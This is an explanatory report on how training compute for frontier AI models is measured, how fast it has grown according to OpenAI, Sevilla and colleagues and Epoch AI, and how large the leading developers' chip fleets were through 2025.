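# The growth of training compute at frontier AI developers, and whether it is near its limits

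## What is training compute, and how is it measured?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. The model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. During training, software feeds the model an example, compares its output with the right one, and adjusts the parameters to make the next output slightly better. It repeats this process a very large number of times.

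Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models and chips, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Some technology executives say growth like that can go on for years. Some researchers say it is close to its limit, and others say that extra compute improves models less and less, however much is available. AI progress might not stop in either case, since compute isn't the only thing that makes models better. All of these arguments rely on estimates, because developers often don't publish how much compute they use.

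### Operations, chips and stages

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. Suleyman (2026), in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, pictures a room full of people with calculators, where each press of the equals key is one FLOP. (Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now works on AI at Microsoft.)

Speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Papers often confuse the two. Many use "FLOPs" for an amount and "FLOPS" for a speed, but *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) uses "FLOPS" for an amount. Counts also vary because chips usually fuse a multiplication and the addition that follows it into one instruction. Chip makers and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* count this as two FLOP, but some measuring software counts it as one, which halves the total.

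AI chips are processors designed to do huge numbers of these operations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from video-game hardware; Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also lists Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Neural networks need simple calculations, and a GPU does thousands of these at once, whereas an ordinary processor does one complicated calculation very fast. Suleyman gives peak speeds of 312 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) for Nvidia's A100 (2020), 989 for the H100 (2022) and 2,250 for the B200 (2024).

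A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in very large amounts of text. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts it according to how well it did. Training compute covers both stages but excludes inference, which is the compute the model uses to produce answers once it is in use.

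### Counting from the model

Anyone who knows how big a model is and how much data went into it can estimate its training compute in one line:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model processes the token by multiplying each parameter by an incoming value and adding the result to a running sum. That takes two FLOP per parameter, or 2N for the token. In the backward pass, the training software works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much compute, or 4N, because each layer requires two calculations of roughly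 the forward pass's size. One finds how the error changes with the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it changes with the layer's inputs, which is needed to repeat the process for the layer before. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token.

The 6ND estimate for OpenAI's GPT-3 closely matches a published figure. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in its table of models.

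The formula leaves some things out, most importantly attention, the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, attention adds a fraction of 2N equal to the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the width of the network. Meta's Llama 3 405B has a width of 16,384, so at 8,000 tokens the omission is about 4%, which is small enough to ignore. At a million tokens, attention takes five times as much compute as everything 2N covers, and *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* reports the same ratio for this model (4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP against 8.1 × 10¹⁷).

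For sparse models, N should be the number of *active* parameters per token, because parameters that a token doesn't pass through add almost no compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, the most common sparse design, many of the parameters sit in separate blocks ("experts"), and a small routing network sends each token through only a few of them. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the active count for such models. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary "dense" model with 50 billion. Using the total parameter count would therefore overstate its training compute by a factor of about twenty.

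Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the formula neatly either. The model first generates attempts, using about 2N operations per token as in inference, and the developer then trains on them, using 6N per token. The total is between 2N and 8N per generated token, depending on how many attempts the developer discards.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

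C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips over the network, and not every calculation splits evenly among thousands of processors. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its model database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, since so much of it is inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5–20% for that stage in its main text and 1–10% in its appendix, which suggests that the figure is not well established.

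Meta's LLaMA 65B allows a comparison of the two methods. Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens in about 21 days on 2,048 A100s, and *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) puts its utilisation at 49%. The hardware method then gives 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP and 6ND gives 5.5 × 10²³. The estimates are close, but they aren't independent, because utilisation figures of this kind start from a count of the model's operations per token. The remaining gap probably comes mostly from attention. The hardware method is useful mainly when an outsider knows the chips and the dates but not the model, and then the utilisation has to be guessed.

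The number of chips used in a training run is sometimes uncertain, even when the size of the cluster is known. Meta built the cluster for Llama 3 405B with 24,000 H100s, but according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it used at most 16,000 of them for pre-training. An estimate of training compute that assumed Meta used the whole cluster would have been at least 50% too high.

### One run, both ways

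Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so

C = 100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

For scale, Epoch AI has put Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶.

By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find which size gave the lowest prediction error at each level of compute. They concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had put most of any increase in compute into size. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 1 trillion parameters should be trained on 21.2 trillion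 tokens. Their projections for other sizes have nearly the same ratio, which gives the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

With D = 20N, the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 120N². For the hardware budget above, about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, this gives N ≈ 1.7 trillion parameters and D ≈ 34 trillion tokens.

A developer with this cluster would not necessarily build that model. First, 1.7 trillion parameters is about a hundred times the size of the largest models in the experiments behind the rule, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that they may be overestimating the best size at large budgets. Second, the rule minimises prediction error for a given *training* budget, but developers also pay for inference, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Small models in particular depart far from the rule. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, in the table in *UberWeb*, has 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training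 tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. At 100 tokens per parameter, the example compute budget would instead train a model of about 750 billion parameters on 75 trillion tokens.

### How far off the estimates can be

When a developer discloses everything, the error is small. For example, published figures for DeepMind's Gopher differ by about 5% (5.46 × 10²³ FLOP in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 5.76 × 10²³ in Hoffmann and colleagues). Frontier developers mostly disclose much less. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into bands, each meant to hold the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. Its GPT-4 estimate is "speculative" because it rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and training duration.

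These bands are wide even for a trend this steep. When compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3 is about eight months of growth, and a factor of 31 is a little over two years.

If details of both the model and the hardware are secret, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from test scores. It fits curves of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses them to estimate the compute that would match the new model's scores. This is reasonable when there is no better method, but it assumes that scores track compute, so Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude such estimates when they study how much compute improves performance.

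### H100-equivalents

Totals for a company or for the world include many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak speed of one H100 in 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast on that measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures capacity rather than work done, so a chip sitting unused in a warehouse counts in full.

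It also hides differences between chips, as Epoch AI acknowledges when it calls the measure an imperfect proxy. One difference is numerical precision, which depends on how many bits a computer uses to store each number. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* notes that formats with more bits are more precise but take more storage and compute to process, so developers have been moving to formats with fewer bits. Halving the bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed. The 989 teraFLOP/s in the example is the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. If the developer had trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the same chips would have done nearly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same hundred days. Epoch AI's database counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. Suleyman writes in his essay that if everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about 22 days to match one second of Nvidia's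 GB300. That is about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, seven times his own figure for the B200, which is from the same Blackwell family. The larger figure is almost certainly for 4-bit operations.

Peak speed also leaves out memory and communication between chips. Denain and Wu note that Nvidia's H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links, and they assume lower utilisation for it. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index for inference that takes both into account. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity of the world's chips grew 4.6 times on that index, against 2.6 times in 8-bit operations. A Russian press report on the work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that a GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of the older H200, with a much smaller lead in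 peak speed. The index is calculated from specifications, and in a test with one real model the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. Because the index measures inference, it is relevant to training mainly through the reinforcement learning stage.

### What counts as compute

A figure for a model's training compute normally refers to the final training run, which produced the released model. Developers also use compute to run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Research compute includes all of this as well as the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Their share of FLOP could be higher, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Because the final run is only part of the total, a developer's research compute can grow while its largest run does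 not, and vice versa.

Physical compute, the FLOP that the chips perform, also differs from effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that lowers the compute needed for a given level of performance. For example, to test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, but on more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. The better method raised effective compute while physical compute stayed the same.

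Suleyman cites unnamed research suggesting that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. If physical compute grows five times a year, effective compute, which combines the two gains, would grow about fourteen times. Growth figures of 5 and 14 can therefore both be correct for the same year. Suleyman, however, uses "effective compute" to mean the number of calculations the hardware performs in practice, which is physical compute after allowing for utilisation.

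Growth rates can be expressed in several ways. Growing fivefold a year is the same as doubling every 5.2 months (12 × log 2 / log 5 = 5.2), or growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten (log₁₀ 5 = 0.7). Epoch AI lists all three for its headline trend. Small differences in the annual rate compound into large ones. Compute that grows fivefold a year increases about 3,100-fold in five years, compared with about 1,000-fold if it grows fourfold a year.

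## How fast has the compute in the largest training runs grown?

Published estimates of growth in training compute range from less than 1.5-fold to more than elevenfold a year. They differ mostly because they cover different models and years, as the methods used to estimate each model's compute were much the same. The later studies, which have more data, put growth among the largest models at fourfold to fivefold a year.

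### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the compute used to train 15 AI systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. They concluded that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5-fold a year.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* covers results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. It counts a network's operations where the original paper described the network fully. Otherwise it works from the hardware, usually assuming 33% utilisation for GPUs. Both methods work for AlexNet, which was trained on two gaming GPUs for five to six days. The hardware method gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and counting operations gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷.

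Amodei and Hernandez gave no confidence interval for the growth rate, but they aimed to estimate each model's compute to within a factor of two to three. Errors of that size have little effect on the growth rate, because compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. If the AlphaGo Zero estimate were three times too high, the doubling time would be about 3.7 months instead of 3.4.

The choice of models matters much more. Compute grew 300,000-fold in the 61 months between those two systems, which is a doubling every 3.4 months, so a line through only the first and last points gives the same answer as the study. AlphaGo Zero also turned out to have used an unusually large amount of compute. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and found that GPT-3, the largest of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months,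 GPT-3 would have used about 550 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020.

### Three eras

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) tried to explain this disagreement using a larger sample of 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. A system qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, made an important advance on the state of the art, or was used in a notable setting. Models from 2020 onwards were too new for most of these tests, so the team chose them by judgement.

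They used the standard fitting method in this field. They plotted the logarithm of each model's compute against publication date and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the growth rate. To estimate the uncertainty, they used a bootstrap, in which they drew 1,000 random resamples of the models, refitted the line to each and measured how much the slope varied. They also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two, to allow for errors in the estimates.

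Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010, compute for ordinary models doubled every 5.7 months. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, companies began to train a separate group of models with 10 to 100 times the compute of others at the time. Compute for that group doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months, but the group contained only 16 models, and the team thought the difference might be noise.

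Treating the large-scale models as a separate group is the weakest part of the analysis. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out these models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. They write that they are not confident in the distinction.

Their data don't really contradict OpenAI's, though. When they fitted only the models from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. The later models gave 4.5 months. A single line through both periods gives 5.7 months, which is slower growth than in either period, because the fitted line for the second period starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, well below the 10²¹ FLOP where the first one ends. The ordinary-sized models alone show a similar drop, from 10²⁰ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

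Sevilla and colleagues offer two readings of the data. In one, a single trend slowed after 2017. In the other, large-scale models split off from the rest in 2015, and OpenAI estimated a fast growth rate because it fitted one line to both groups. A jump from ordinary models to a much bigger budget makes the line steep, but a company can't repeat that jump every year.

### Four to five times a year

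Epoch AI updated this work in 2024 with 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the earlier paper. It found that the compute used to train these models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year.

The 2022 paper defined frontier models by the threshold for unusually large models, while the new study counted every model that was among the ten largest when it came out. On the same data, frontier training compute grew 5.3 times a year from 2010 to May 2024 under the new definition and 3.7 times a year under the old one. Over five years, that is a sixfold difference in the predicted size of a run. The choice of ten hardly matters, since any number from 5 to 20 gives growth of between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year.

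Epoch AI found that a line with a bend fit the top ten better than a single straight line in every bootstrap resample. The best fit put the bend around 2018, after which compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. That figure excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute on simulated games. Including both lowers the growth rate after the bend to 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that researchers before 2018 were using far less hardware than they could have, so they could scale up quickly until runs reached about 10²² FLOP, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters.

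Compute for notable language models grew 9.5 times a year from 2017 to 2024, because they started small. They caught up with the largest game-playing systems around mid-2020, and growth among the top ten language models then slowed to about 5 times a year. The study's fastest growth rate, 10.9 times a year, is for OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone, but that estimate is based on only five models and its uncertainty interval runs from 4 to 63 times a year.

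As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release in March 2023. Growth of four times a year would give a largest model of about 10²⁵ FLOP by then, and five times a year would give 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵, which is a good match, but GPT-4 was among the data used to find the growth rate. Using only data from before GPT-3 gives growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier ones. Extrapolating at those rates puts the largest model of March 2023 between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a ninefold range.

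The current headline figure for growth in training compute is fivefold a year, for the five largest language models since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year.

| Study | Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | none given |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 2.5–6.9 (95%) |
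| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 1.6–3.0 (95%) |
| Epoch AI | All notable | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | Top 10 | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | Top 10, without the AlphaGo outliers | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | Top 10 language models | mid-2020–2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | Top 5 language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6 (90%) |

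The intervals understate the uncertainty because they account for chance in which models were sampled, but not for the choices of what counts as a frontier model, when the period starts and whether to exclude AlphaGo.

### The landmark runs

| Run | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Disclosed or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Sept 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | Estimated, from a disclosed design |
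| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | about 1.4 × 10²³ | Estimated, at 300,000 times AlexNet |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Estimated |
| Gemini Ultra | Dec 2023 | about 5 × 10²⁵ | Estimated |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | about 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Estimated |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Estimated |

xAI's Grok 3 was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

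From AlexNet to Grok 4, training compute grew about a billionfold in just under 13 years, or 5.1 times a year. It grew 5.7 times a year from AlexNet to GPT-3, 4.4 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 4.0 times from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The recent figures are too uncertain to establish that this apparent gradual slowdown is real. If the GPT-4 estimate is off by a factor of three, growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 could be anywhere from 2.5 to 6.4 times a year.

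The compute used in record-setting runs can also grow more slowly than the compute used in the top five. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. GPT-3 was already very large in 2020, so part of the fivefold annual trend may come from other developers catching up with it.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

A developer can increase the compute in a run by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these for frontier models since 2018. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 (10th to 90th percentile range 1.50–1.91), the length of runs by a factor of 1.53 (1.37–1.71) and the speed of each chip by a factor of 1.41 (1.36–1.48).

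The product of these three growth rates is about 3.6 times a year, somewhat less than the 4.2 times a year that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group. The two figures differ because developers don't disclose the same details about every model, so each trend is based on a slightly different set of models. Among the models for which all three numbers are available, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year.

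More chips account for about 41% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%, using logarithms because the three factors multiply. Among the five largest models alone, more chips account for nearly half. Better utilisation may also have contributed, perhaps by a factor of 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

AlexNet's training run used two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 teraFLOP/s. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s, although at lower numerical precision. That is an increase of up to 8,000-fold in the number of chips and about 600-fold in peak speed per chip.

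If developers had relied on better hardware alone, with the same number of chips and the same length of run, training compute would have grown by a factor of only about 1.4 a year. The rest of the growth required them to buy or rent more chips, or to run the ones they had for longer.

In a study of 38 large language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that the length of training runs had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. Without that, fivefold annual growth in compute would have been about 3.6-fold. The growth in run length is a particular problem for projecting the trend forward, because developers have economic reasons not to train a model for much longer than nine months.

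### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, seems to have broken the pattern. Epoch AI argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Epoch AI bases this on its own estimates and on reasoning about OpenAI's incentives, and says the exact numbers are uncertain.

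The argument starts from how developers split compute between pre-training and post-training, which is all the training that follows, including reinforcement learning. Until 2024 they typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024 they worked out how to use reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and far cheaper because post-training used so little of the total.

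Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers, supposing that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training might perform equally well. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it chose to use less. It could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or kept post-training a smaller model until the total matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. The new kind of post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good practice tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since at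 least November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, which may have played a part, but Epoch AI doubts this was decisive because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

Even so, Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's overall spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A larger share of it went to experiments and a smaller share to the final training run.

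GPT-5 was also less unusual than it looks. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it by about 56. The fivefold trend describes the largest training runs, which kept growing but in 2024 and 2025 often did not produce the most capable models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming its rivals.

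Epoch AI expected this phase to be short. It cites an estimate that developers were increasing the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months. Developers could then keep scaling post-training only by making the whole run much larger. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would use much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that shortages of data or practice tasks might hinder this, and that growth might not stay on its old trend for long.

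A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. It is not obvious whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute that went into the larger one.

### Has the trend held since mid-2025?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company described the training run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). If "largest" refers to compute and not just the number of chips, Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 was right.

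A run could be OpenAI's largest and still fall well short of the fivefold annual trend, so being the largest doesn't show that the trend has held. If Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, growth of five times a year implies about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run by September 2026 and about 5 × 10²⁷ by December. With Epoch AI's interval of four to six times a year, the December figure is between 3.6 and 6.3 × 10²⁷. Extending fivefold growth from GPT-3 instead gives more than 10²⁸ by December, because Grok 4 was already below the trend line from GPT-3.

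OpenAI's remarks give about half the information needed to compare Astra with these figures. The chip count is fairly reliable, despite some confusion in the press. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that Astra's training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. The article also describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks, apparently a misreading of a post by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Each of those racks holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million, while the largest data centre known to Epoch AI has the capacity of only 1.5 million H100s.

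The run length, number format and utilisation are missing. *GPT 6*, an outside commentator's tracking page, gives only approximate dates for pre-training, from January to July 2026. The hardware formula can still show how much the compute estimate depends on the missing values. The figures below assume 100,000 chips, each with the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which is 2,250 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers.

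| Assumptions for Astra | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied growth per year since Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days, 16-bit, 30% utilisation | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.1× |
| 100 days, 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.7× |
| 180 days, 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 5.3× |

All three rows are plausible. In the first, the record barely rose in 14 months, and in the last it kept up with the trend. The middle row looks more likely than either, partly because reinforcement learning runs at low utilisation, but this is a guess because OpenAI has kept the run's details private. The total could also be somewhat higher, since OpenAI said "more than".

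One forum estimate puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the middle row. Its author assumes that a developer pre-trains on the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for three months, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, and guesses that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is at about this scale. If that were the record at the end of 2026, compute would have only doubled each year since Grok 4. But the author expects new data centres to allow a model of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027, so growth could look slow for a year and then mostly catch up. These are amateur guesses about secret runs, and they count only pre-training.

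There seem to be no better public estimates for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Google's Gemini 4 or xAI's models after Grok 4. The ten most recent items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, up to 3 December 2026, cover topics such as chips, spending and data centres, but none is a study of the compute in a particular training run. Two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, now lead Epoch's capabilities index. How much new training went into either is not public, and a developer can release an updated model without repeating the pre-training.

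Epoch AI's headline figure, in its dashboard of November 2026, is still growth of five times a year since 2020. This doesn't settle the matter, because the dashboard doesn't date the last model in the data. It puts the total increase at about 10,000-fold, which takes a little under six years at that rate. Nearly seven years of growth at that rate, from the start of 2020 to November 2026, would have come to about 60,000-fold. The total is rounded, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the trend rests mostly on models from 2025 and earlier. The summary that gives the interval still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Its entry for the largest data centre is out of date, so the one for Grok 4 may be too.

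Epoch AI's 2025 projections are just as hard to check. Assuming training compute grows 4.6 times a year, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Counting these models would be a useful test, but even in 2023 Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable models.

When developers don't disclose training compute, researchers usually infer it from benchmark scores, but this method has become less reliable. Epoch AI used it to look for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP whose developers hadn't disclosed their compute. If Epoch is right that GPT-5 beat its predecessor on many tasks with less training compute, an estimate based on GPT-5's scores would have been too high.

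Published data therefore cannot show whether training compute kept growing fivefold a year through 2026 or slowed to twofold a year or less after Grok 4. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt about its own model by publishing how long it trained Astra and in what number format.

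## How much computing power do the developers have, and how much goes to training?

Developers keep most details of individual training runs secret but have revealed more about their total computing power. OpenAI has disclosed how much electricity its data centres can draw, and in late 2026 Anthropic published its spending on compute in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Both disclosures suggest the leading developers' fleets of chips have been growing about fourfold a year. Most of that capacity does not go into final training runs.

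### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI's computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023. It tripled to 0.6 GW over the next year and reached about 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into a 17-fold rise in H100-equivalents over those two years.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases the conversion on how much power each chip uses. An H100 uses 1,275 watts, including its share of the server around it, and networking and other equipment add about 14%, so one megawatt runs about 690 H100s. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, uses 2,090 watts on the same basis but is 2.53 times as fast, so one megawatt of GB200s provides as much computing power as about 1,210 H100s.

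OpenAI hasn't said exactly which chips it rents. It mostly uses Nvidia's, on contracts that last several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales about three months earlier, to allow time for installation.

| End of year | OpenAI's power (GW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515 |
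| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Power grew 9.5-fold and computing capacity per megawatt 1.8-fold, which multiply to 17.

That figure is imprecise, mainly because its starting value is. OpenAI appears to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, so its 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. Rounding alone means the total increase could be anywhere from 13-fold to 23-fold, or 3.6 to 4.8 times a year. OpenAI also didn't specify whether it was counting only the computing equipment or the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that it counted only the equipment, partly because counting the whole site would leave OpenAI with little more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which seems too low.

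As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the size of OpenAI's fleet from its reported cloud bills, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and typical hourly prices for renting a chip. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, a third higher than the estimate from power. The fleet therefore grew 4.5-fold during 2025 according to the power estimates, but 3.2-fold according to the estimates from cloud bills.

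### The five largest fleets

Epoch AI has made similar estimates for four other developers. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

| Developer | Dec 2024 (H100-equivalents) | Dec 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval for Dec 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.8× |
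| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.0× |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, 4.2 times the total a year earlier. The new total was probably less than half of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so these developers' compute could grow faster than the world's supply for a while.

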